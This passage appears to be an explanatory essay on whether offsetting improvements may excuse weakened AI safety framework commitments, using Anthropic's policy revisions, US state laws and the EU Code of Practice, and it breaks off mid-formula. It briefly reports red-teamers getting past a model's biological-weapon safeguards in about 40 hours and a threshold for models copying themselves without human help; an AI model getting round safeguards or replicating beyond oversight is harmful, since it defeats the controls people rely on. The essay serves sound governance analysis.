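# Whether offsetting improvements may excuse a weakened AI safety commitment

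## What a framework revision is and what it means to net its effects

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Large developers began publishing these policies voluntarily, and California has required them since January 2026, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. When developers revise a framework, they often loosen one promise while strengthening or adding another. A reviewer sorting revisions into those that need a close look and those that do not must then decide whether the improvement may excuse the weakening, so that the revision as a whole passes this first check. The reviewer could judge every weakening alone, judge only the total effect, or give credit for an improvement under certain conditions.

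### What a framework contains

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the usual parts of a safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy begins with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace Anthropic's whole staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic tests whether its models have reached a threshold. For models past the weapons threshold, it promises safeguards including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), access controls and security measures.

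The policy also requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but the requirement lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. A named officer runs the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its procedures.

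Anthropic can change any of this. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's own structure. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and logs the differences. The policy does not require a regulator's consent. The online version history (Anthropic, 2026) and July's update together make nine versions since September 2023, five of them in a span of less than five months in 2026.

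### Hard and soft commitments

A commitment is a statement in a framework that the developer will or will not do something specific. A hard commitment, such as a promise not to release any model that fails a named test, has a definite trigger, a required action and a breach that outsiders could recognise. A soft commitment is a goal, an intention or a reporting duty that leaves the developer free to choose the action. One example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety improvements whose goals the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

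Many real commitments fall somewhere in between. The action required by Anthropic's duty to delay is clear enough, but the trigger is the company's own judgement of what its competitors will soon build, so an outsider would struggle to show a breach. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies.

Reporting duties are hard to classify for a different reason. A duty to publish a report every six months is definite, because anyone can check whether the report came out. But it doesn't specify what the developer must do about the danger in the report, so it belongs with the soft commitments.

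### Offsets and netting

An offset is an improvement that a developer offers to make up for a weakened commitment. Netting a revision means weighing its gains against its losses and judging only the balance. This is easy in accounting, where gains and losses are both measured in money, but with a safety framework it can be hard even to say what counts as a gain.

Anthropic's July 2026 update narrowed the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also added a duty to disclose, at a high level, when the public version of a report contains redactions. Compared with the old text, the first change is a loss and the second is a gain. But Anthropic says in its changelog that its previous Risk Report already met the new disclosure standard, so the new duty only commits the company to something it was already doing. That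 commitment is worth something, though probably less than a new practice would be.

Two invented revisions make the difficulties easier to compare.

Revision A changes how often a developer tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer had promised a round of tests every three months, and now promises one every six months with twice the testing effort in each. Anthropic made a change similar to the first half of this revision in October 2024, when it lengthened its own testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It also wrote in its version history that the latest round had finished three days late, and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work.

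Revision A buys no extra testing over a year. Four rounds at the old effort cost the same as two rounds at double effort, so the developer has only concentrated the work. Whether that helps depends on how good the old tests were, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a model gains a dangerous capability at a random moment, and each later round of tests catches it with probability *p*, independently of the rounds before. If rounds come *T* months apart, the average delay before anyone notices is

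*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) months.

If tests run every three months and each has a 50 per cent chance of catching the capability, the average delay before detection is 4.5 months. Six-monthly tests match that only if each has an 80 per cent chance of catching it. Even perfect six-monthly tests leave an average delay of three months, so if the three-monthly tests already caught the capability more than two-thirds of the time, no improvement in the tests can make up for the longer interval.

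Tests may miss a capability for the same reason every time, for example because the testers do not know how to draw it out of the model. In that case, repeating a bad test achieves little, and deeper testing is worth far more than the formula implies. The longest possible wait for the next test has also doubled from three months to six, however good the tests are, which matters to anyone who cares about the worst case instead of the average. So even when the gain and the loss concern the same activity, whether one outweighs the other depends on the estimate of *p*, whether misses repeat, and whether one judges by the average or the worst case.

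Revision B is harder to judge. The old framework required the developer to halt deployment of a model that crossed a stated threshold without stated safeguards. The new one replaces that duty with a duty to publish risk reports at regular intervals. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which introduced Risk Reports, is the closest real case. One argument for the exchange is that reports inform regulators, customers and other researchers, who may then press for better safeguards. Another is that a duty to halt is worth little if the developer would never have honoured it.

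But it is unclear what unit could measure both sides. A halt keeps a dangerous model away from users. A report about the danger reduces it only if somebody with the power to act reads the report and acts in time. Revision A comes close to a like-for-like offset, meaning one that acts on the same hazard and does the same job as the commitment it replaces. Revision B concerns the same hazard but does a different job.

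### Screening and review

A developer could get credit for an offset at two points, screening and review. Screening is a quick first test of whether a revision needs fuller review. Review then determines whether the revision is acceptable. The US rule on changes to nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59, does a similar kind of sorting by setting out which changes an operator may make without the regulator's prior approval.

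Crediting an offset has different effects at review and at screening. At review, the offset is one piece of evidence among others. The reviewer of Revision A can ask what the extra effort will go toward, check how often the old tests missed things, and talk to the people who run them. If the developer has oversold the improvement, there is a fair chance that someone will notice. At screening, the credit determines whether anyone asks those questions. A screener who accepts the doubled effort at face value sends Revision A through without anyone estimating *p*.

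One can therefore consistently refuse credit for offsetting improvements at screening and allow it at review. A strict screener would flag Revision A for review because the interval between tests got longer, and the reviewer might then approve it because the new tests are much better.

The strict screen does have drawbacks. Reviews take expert time, and if most revisions loosen something, a screen that ignores every offset will send most of them to review and filter out few. A developer that issues five versions in under five months, as Anthropic did in 2026, could keep a review body busy with minor changes. It might also come to leave poor commitments in place to avoid a review.

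### What the law requires when a framework changes

American and European rules on framework changes rely mostly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its framework duties on large frontier developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment and security. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

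The statute largely leaves the framework's content to the company. It does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow what it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government to check their claims.

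Section 22757.12 contains no rule on netting. Its requirement to publish and justify changes applies to material modifications of the framework and does not mention risk, so a large improvement seems to count just as a large weakening would. On that reading, both Revision A and Revision B need publication and a justification, whatever the balance of their effects. A developer could argue that a revision whose gains and losses cancel out is not material, and so needs no justification, but the wording gives this argument less support.

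The developer may well use the justification to argue that an offset makes up for the loss, and the section gives no official the power to reject the revision if the offset is inadequate. The section does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that invented an offset could therefore violate this prohibition, but one that sincerely overrated an offset probably would not.

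The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly the same on this point. It repeats the 30-day duty to publish and justify, does not define "material modification", and has no netting rule either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This matters for Revision B because a developer that deploys a model in breach of its duty to halt risks a penalty, whereas one that first deletes the duty and publishes its reasons on time does not, at least on that ground.

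Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *SB0315*, which uses the same clause on material modifications. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state is the first to require independent audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditors assess whether a company complies. A company could comply fully with a framework weaker than last year's.

The document a developer calls its safety framework may not be the one the law requires it to follow. Anthropic states that it handles requirements that differ from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, such as the specific thresholds in SB 53, in separate compliance documents, so a change to the policy need not change those documents.

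The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) asks signatories to attach a changelog to every framework update, saying how and why the framework changed. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of approving it internally. The public may get only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

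None of the Code's ten commitments contains a rule on netting the effects of a framework revision, but two provisions limit what an offset could achieve. First, signatories must show that each systemic risk they have identified is acceptable, and that the overall risk is too, so a gain against cyberattacks cannot make up for an unacceptable biological risk. Second, signatories may depart from the Code's listed security measures only if their alternatives achieve the same objectives. This second provision is the closest thing to an offset rule in any of these texts, but it covers only security.

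Revision A could probably pass under the Code with a changelog entry, provided the new testing schedule still met the state of the art. Under Revision B, a signatory would delete its own duty to halt, but the Code would still require it to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary (Samwald et al.).

California may move in the same direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing through training and deployment. These proposals are not yet law. Developers could not use offsetting improvements to justify falling below a baseline, but they could still use them to justify weakening commitments that exceed it.

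## The view that each weakened commitment must be judged alone

The strictest position on offsets is that a screener should flag any revision that weakens a commitment, however much the same revision improves elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter replied with a blunt version of this view, accepting many kinds of change but saying that "walking back safety commitments isn't one of them". Few critics say that a developer may never loosen a commitment. The view is easier to defend as a rule for screening, because a screener can flag a revision without rejecting it.

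Strict screening also needs less information than netting. Suppose a revision changes several commitments, and let *d*ᵢ be the change in the strength of commitment *i*, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. A strict screener flags the revision if any *d*ᵢ is negative, and so needs to know only the direction of each change. A netting screener flags it only if the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ is negative, where *w*ᵢ is a weight for the importance of commitment *i*, and so also needs the size of each change and the weight of each commitment.

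### Gains and losses without a common unit

Different commitments guard against different failures. Security controls make a model harder to steal, capability tests reveal what it can do, and an anonymous reporting channel helps staff expose breaches of the policy. A screener needs a common unit to measure whether a gain in one outweighs a loss in another.

The probability of a catastrophe is the obvious common measure, but developers can't estimate it well enough to compare small changes in it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger they guard against was small. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the developer can't tell how high a risk is, a screener working from a changelog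 is unlikely to be able to weigh a slight increase in one risk against a slight decrease in another.

Developers do compare unlike safety measures, though, because they have limited staff and money. Karnofsky worries that the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to underinvest in duller security work that would help against many threats. A rule that no gain could ever make up for a loss would lock in such a mistake. That is a good reason to let somebody weigh the two kinds of security work, but doing so requires knowledge of the company's systems and likely attackers, which a reviewer has time to gather and a screener doesn't.

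### Exchanging one barrier for another

Defence in depth means relying on several independent barriers, so that one failure does not cause an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) lists three for a reactor: the cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse of its models, each meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. It would control who got access, block dangerous exchanges as they happened, monitor conversations more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, or techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

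A simple calculation shows what can go wrong when a developer gives up one barrier and strengthens another. Suppose three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, so that all three fail together one time in 1,000. The developer removes one and improves another until it fails only one time in 100. The chance that both remaining barriers fail is still one in 1,000, and on paper the exchange costs nothing. But the developer knows the old failure rates from experience, whereas the new one is a forecast. If there is a one-in-five chance that the improvement does nothing, the overall risk becomes

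0.1 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0028,

which is nearly three times what it was. A screener who accepts the forecast will miss this.

This argument covers fewer commitments than it seems to. A publication deadline or a reporting channel doesn't directly protect people from a dangerous model the way a containment building protects a town from a reactor. Even real barriers may be less independent than they look. Anthropic planned to update its real-time classifiers with data from the other layers, and suggested using its own models for the slower monitoring, so one blind spot could weaken several layers at once. If two layers already tend to fail together, losing one matters less than the calculation implies.

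### Commitments meant to bind when they are costly

A developer makes a commitment partly to bind itself later, when keeping the commitment has become burdensome. If it may then substitute an improvement of its own choosing, the commitment hardly constrains it. A borrower who owes money can't settle the debt with a painting unless the lender agrees to take it. On the strict view, review similarly lets someone other than the developer accept or refuse the substitute.

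Much of the criticism of Anthropic's rewrite reflected this view. The company had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, and added Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), wrote that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make later trust and coordination harder. He credited the company for announcing the change openly instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. He said the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable.

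Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on whether it had made one, since the old policy always allowed revisions. The policy also had an escape clause, whose changes Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). At first the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

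But Anthropic's staff often described the policy as firmer than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to the mast. He also cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger answers that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines, and never said they wouldn't move. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, thinks the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, or who made important plans because of it.

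### Broken promises and higher risk

The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is separate from the charge that its new policy is more dangerous. A forum user called aysja made both in reply to Karnofsky, saying that people had relied on the pause commitment when choosing careers, and that the new policy seemed even less safe because it left Anthropic free to deploy very unsafe models.

Mowshowitz took up the second charge in another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), where he judged the policy as a new document. He objected that nothing in it has to happen before Anthropic can release a model, and that the company decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and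 no single moment sets off an alarm. He was worried about the loss of fixed thresholds, but his concern also applies to netting, because a screener who approves a long series of roughly balanced revisions may never see one that looks alarming.

Williams and Freund also treat lost trust and higher risk as separate concerns. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they had always doubted that it would pause. Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the rewrite, partly because they believe Risk Reports help compensate for the lost commitment. But they worry that other companies will copy the loosening without the added transparency. An offsetting improvement at one company does not reduce the risk from a competitor that copies only the weakened commitment.

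An offset can answer the objection that a weakened commitment raises risk if it makes the model or its deployment safer, but it can't answer the objection that the developer broke a promise, since people who relied on a pause didn't ask for a report. Still, the broken promise is a poor reason to refuse the revision. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments purely because it made them. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. A strict screen fits that position because it requires the developer to explain each loosening to a reviewer, who may still approve it.

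Karnofsky replies that a binding commitment can require a company to do the wrong thing. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain high capability thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a damaging unilateral pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked those capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. aysja sees the same pressure as evidence that Anthropic can't govern itself, and thinks removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding is a strange remedy. Both could be right, since a commitment may distort a company's risk assessments and still be the only thing that would stop a release. A screener can't determine whether that is the case from the text of a revision, which is a reason to send the question to review.

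### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can usually spot a weakened commitment by comparing two documents, but whether a promised improvement happens depends on what the company does later. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it published a marked-up copy showing the change. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals, including completing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The public has to take the company's word for how good that report is. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

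This difference doesn't always hold. Some gains appear in the text, such as the power that Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026 to request outside review of Risk Reports, and some loosenings are hard to find. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), Garrison Lovely reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a higher tier of safeguards. He later added that Anthropic's version history page didn't explicitly highlight the change, but that a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. The same page has marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not of version 3.0, the complete rewrite, where readers would need one most.

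A screener may also struggle to tell whether a change loosens a commitment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that doubles the rate of progress. This could mean doubling overall progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the former. Anthropic presented the edit as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy. But researchers' productivity would probably double first, because progress also depends on computing power. The edit therefore ruled out the reading that would probably have triggered the threshold sooner. A strict screener should probably flag it, though a reasonable one might not.

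### The cost of a false alarm

The last argument for strict screening is that a false alarm does little harm. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes 10 CFR 50.59, which sorts plant changes using several separate criteria, as a threshold for regulatory review and "not the final determination of safety". If the same holds for AI frameworks, flagging a good revision only delays it.

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a revision does harm that a review would prevent, *L* is the size of that harm and *B* is the burden of flagging the revision. A screener should flag the revision whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If the harm is 100 times the burden, the screener should flag any revision with more than a one per cent chance of causing such harm. Many weakened commitments would exceed that threshold, and the harms at issue in these frameworks could be far larger than 100 times the burden.

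But any improvements that developers abandon because of a flag count against flagging. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft, nuclear operators withdrew some beneficial changes on learning that they would need a licence amendment. They also sought amendments for many changes with little or no effect on their plants. Regulators revised the rule in 1999, for the first time in over 30 years, partly to let changes with minimal safety impact go ahead without prior approval.

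This account comes from an industry trade body that wanted a lighter process, and it includes no count of the lost improvements or estimate of their value. The amendment process, rather than the first screen, deterred operators. A change that failed the screen went to a fuller evaluation, and only some evaluated changes needed an amendment. The episode is therefore better evidence against a burdensome review than against a strict screen. Still, a developer deciding whether to propose a change will consider the whole process, including what follows a failed screen.

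Including this deterrent in the calculation can change the result substantially. Suppose the harm is 100 units and the burden of the review itself is one. If a flag leads developers to drop a good revision one time in four, and a good revision is worth 20 units, the screener should flag only revisions with about a six per cent chance or more of being harmful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for strict screening depends on keeping reviews quick. It would also help if a flag did not imply wrongdoing. Mowshowitz regards public anger as the mechanism that enforced the old commitments, so for now a developer that loosens one may worry more about bad press than about the work of a review.

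Strict screening could also discourage developers from making ambitious commitments, because adding a commitment is easy but removing it later requires a review. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had thought that loosening it was inherently dishonourable. He began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He led the rewrite and so has a stake in the point, but the incentive he describes is real. It is less clear whether the incentive does harm, since Habryka thinks Anthropic should never have published the old policy and might have welcomed a rule that made the company promise less.

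### Applying the view to Revisions A and B

A strict screener flags Revision A, which replaces quarterly tests with deeper half-yearly ones, but the reviewer may well approve it. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests in 2024, it disclosed that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Deeper tests could improve a lot on tests with such gaps. The developer can't avoid the flag by adding the deeper tests separately, because the effort for them comes from the cancelled rounds. If review is slow, the flag may deter the developer from a worthwhile change and leave it running four rushed rounds a year.

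Revision B, which replaces a duty to halt deployment with a duty to publish risk reports, also gets a flag, but the developer can limit the delay by publishing the reports at once, which weakens nothing, and sending only the deletion of the duty to halt to review. Karnofsky would object that the old thresholds put pressure on whoever writes the reports to argue that the models fall below them. He may be right, and a reviewer might accept the deletion for that reason. During the review, the duty to halt would stay in force and the public would already have the reports.

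## The view that a revision should be judged by its total effect

Supporters of netting argue that a safety framework exists to lower risk, so a revision that lowers total risk should pass even if it loosens one clause. A reviewer who lets a developer delete its duty to halt presumably thinks the rest of the revision makes up for the loss, and supporters of netting would let a screener reach that conclusion too.

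Anthropic defended its February 2026 rewrite on similar grounds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the total risk could rise.

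The current policy also allows some trading between safeguards. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the protections it described in a Risk Report and try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. If all its closest competitors can show that they have contained the danger, Anthropic promises to match their overall reduction in risk, but it may use different safeguards. Neither clause governs revisions of the policy itself, but Anthropic could fairly ask why it may not trade written commitments on similar terms.

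### Problems with judging clause by clause

Developers write commitments about models that don't exist yet, and some of those commitments turn out to be mistakes. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had originally chosen didn't call for those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a fixed figure for how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, because specific methods go out of date. Both changes count as losses under a clause-by-clause test, although neither made anyone less safe if Anthropic was right about them.

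Such a test also favours developers that promise little. A strict screener flags a company that goes from monthly tests to quarterly ones, but always passes a company that never promised more than a yearly test, even though the second company tests less. Anthropic's approach to external review suggests that this worry affects real decisions. Its policy automatically requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research. Karnofsky thinks the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier. He says the threshold is high partly because time was short, but also because Anthropic might regret the commitment if it couldn't find a suitable reviewer.

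He also argues that rigid commitments divert effort to compliance. Safety-minded staff often do the extra work, which leaves them less time for what they consider more important. And when the people carrying out a rule find it unreasonable, they may follow its wording and forget its purpose.

A strict screen could even encourage a company to weaken a commitment in substance without deleting it. Anthropic's old policy left the higher levels of safeguards largely undefined. Anthropic writes that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A screener comparing the old text with such a revision might have seen only a vague commitment becoming more specific, and approved it.

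### Karnofsky's case for the 2026 rewrite

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends a real revision in detail on these grounds. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards urgently, give regulators tested practices to adopt, and create more agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, so he doesn't think losing the pause commitment defeats the policy's purpose. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption for or against change.

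Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics. Anthropic had to build classifiers, and teams with different managers and priorities had to run them in live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. A public goal with the leadership's support got these teams to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

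He thinks the results on security were mixed, and he worries about the focus on model weights. One of the main measures was to limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which he considers a reasonable bet. But staff disagreed about what the old standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such employees, in which case Anthropic probably met it even without the new limits.

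Karnofsky's main complaint is about the requirements that would have come next. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next weapons threshold or could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

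He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says a runner gets a better five-kilometre time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. When Anthropic drew up the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it asked who would need to help with each goal, whether those people thought it was doable, and in what circumstances the company might regret setting it. If staff miss a goal, he expects the miss to embarrass the company and be reflected in performance reviews.

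There is some early evidence that the Roadmap works, since at least some of the promised gains have arrived. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal didn't obviously conflict with its commercial interests, so this is weak evidence about what will happen when a goal does conflict with them.

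Karnofsky is enthusiastic about Risk Reports because of a report on safeguards that Anthropic published in 2025. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged risky changes without forbidding any. He expects the new reports to be more honest than assessments under the old policy, because the company faces less severe consequences for an unwelcome finding. He also likes that the new reports cover models Anthropic uses only internally.

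He thinks external review could matter a great deal, but it is the least tested of the additions. A reviewer with access to company secrets could publish an unreasonable judgement, and Anthropic would struggle to respond without revealing the secrets. He wants to gain experience with these reviews before the company has to rely on them.

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding promise, and he also acknowledges limits to the new policy. Nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap, and embarrassment is a weaker threat than having to stop training models. He calls it "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will drive as much work as the old commitments did, and he doubts that either policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. He believes the rewrite's total effect is good but does not quantify it.

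### Objections from the comments

Some people who replied to Karnofsky disputed parts of his account. Habryka questioned the success against jailbreaks, guessing that people could get past any model's safeguards with roughly ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. The team behind the example agreed, but said that it had later got past the biological safeguards too, in about 40 hours, and that a fix had followed. Although resistance to jailbreaks is one of the easier gains to measure, informed people still disagreed about how much Anthropic had achieved.

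aysja called it misleading to present the end of the pause commitment as the natural growth of a living document. People had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, she or he wrote, and not to abandon the whole structure of if-then commitments. Karnofsky answered that other major projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same here. He also rejected the idea that a more flexible policy is necessarily a more reckless one. It would make sense to equate the two, he said, if pausing were clearly the best way to reduce risk, and he doesn't think it is.

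A commenter raised a more fundamental objection by comparing the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Once one side has launched its missiles, retaliation does no good, but a credible threat to retaliate may prevent the launch. A commitment to pause might likewise have discouraged companies from racing, even if pausing looks pointless once a race is under way. An estimate made during the race would include the disadvantages of keeping the commitment but not the benefit it was supposed to bring earlier. Karnofsky's post contains a partial answer, that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible commitment would have prevented the race either, but noted that Anthropic's had not been credible.

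I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Karnofsky treats political support for slowing AI as outside Anthropic's control. McInnis argued that the company's leaders could help create that support by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. More generally, a developer weighing the total effect of a revision will see less harm in loosening a commitment if it assumes its example doesn't influence others.

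The argument about pausing became more complicated on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not written the pause into the policy.

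Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. The pause does suggest that a developer may hold back a model without the old commitment, in which case deleting that commitment did less harm than critics feared. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

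### The net test and what it requires

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. Let Δ*h*ᵢ be the difference that change *i* makes to expected harm, positive if it raises the harm and negative if it lowers it. On the simplest version of the net test, a revision with *n* changes passes if

Δ*h*₁ + Δ*h*₂ + … + Δ*h*ₙ ≤ 0.

To judge a revision by its total effect, a screener needs an estimate of each change's effect, in a common unit. The screener also needs to know how the changes affect one another and have some reason to trust whoever made the estimates.

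Revision A replaces quarterly tests with half-yearly ones at double the effort. Both changes affect how long a dangerous capability goes unnoticed, so a screener can measure both in months if harm grows steadily with delay. Under the formula given earlier, the revision passes only if each half-yearly round has a probability of at least 4*p*/(2 + *p*) of catching the capability, where *p* is the probability for each quarterly round.

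The screener probably doesn't know *p*. Suppose the quarterly tests are equally likely to have a 30 or a 60 per cent chance of catching the capability, and the deeper tests would have a 75 per cent chance. The expected delay falls from six months to five, so the revision passes. But if the correct figure for the quarterly tests is 60 per cent, the delay rises from three and a half months to five, so the revision has an even chance of making things worse. Any decision under uncertainty can go wrong, but here a reviewer might find out which figure is right before the developer cancels any tests.

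Revision A also shows why a screener can't add up separate estimates for each change. In the earlier break-even case, the old tests have a 50 per cent chance of catching the capability and the deeper ones an 80 per cent chance. Lengthening the interval alone would raise the average delay from 4.5 months to nine, a loss of 4.5 months. Deepening the tests alone would cut it to 2.25 months, a gain of 2.25. Adding these estimates gives a net loss of 2.25 months, so the revision would fail. But the two changes together leave the average delay at 4.5 months, so the revision should pass. Adding the estimates gives the wrong answer because better tests save more time when the tests are further apart. A sound net test therefore has to compare expected harm under the whole new framework with expected harm under the whole old one.

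Revision B, which replaces a duty to halt deployment with a duty to publish risk reports, seemed to have no common unit. A defender of netting could propose one: the chance that a dangerous model reaches users without the required safeguards. Let *h* be the chance that the developer would hold such a model back under the old duty, and *v* the chance that it would do so voluntarily. Let *r* be the chance that a published report leads outsiders to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. The revision breaks even when

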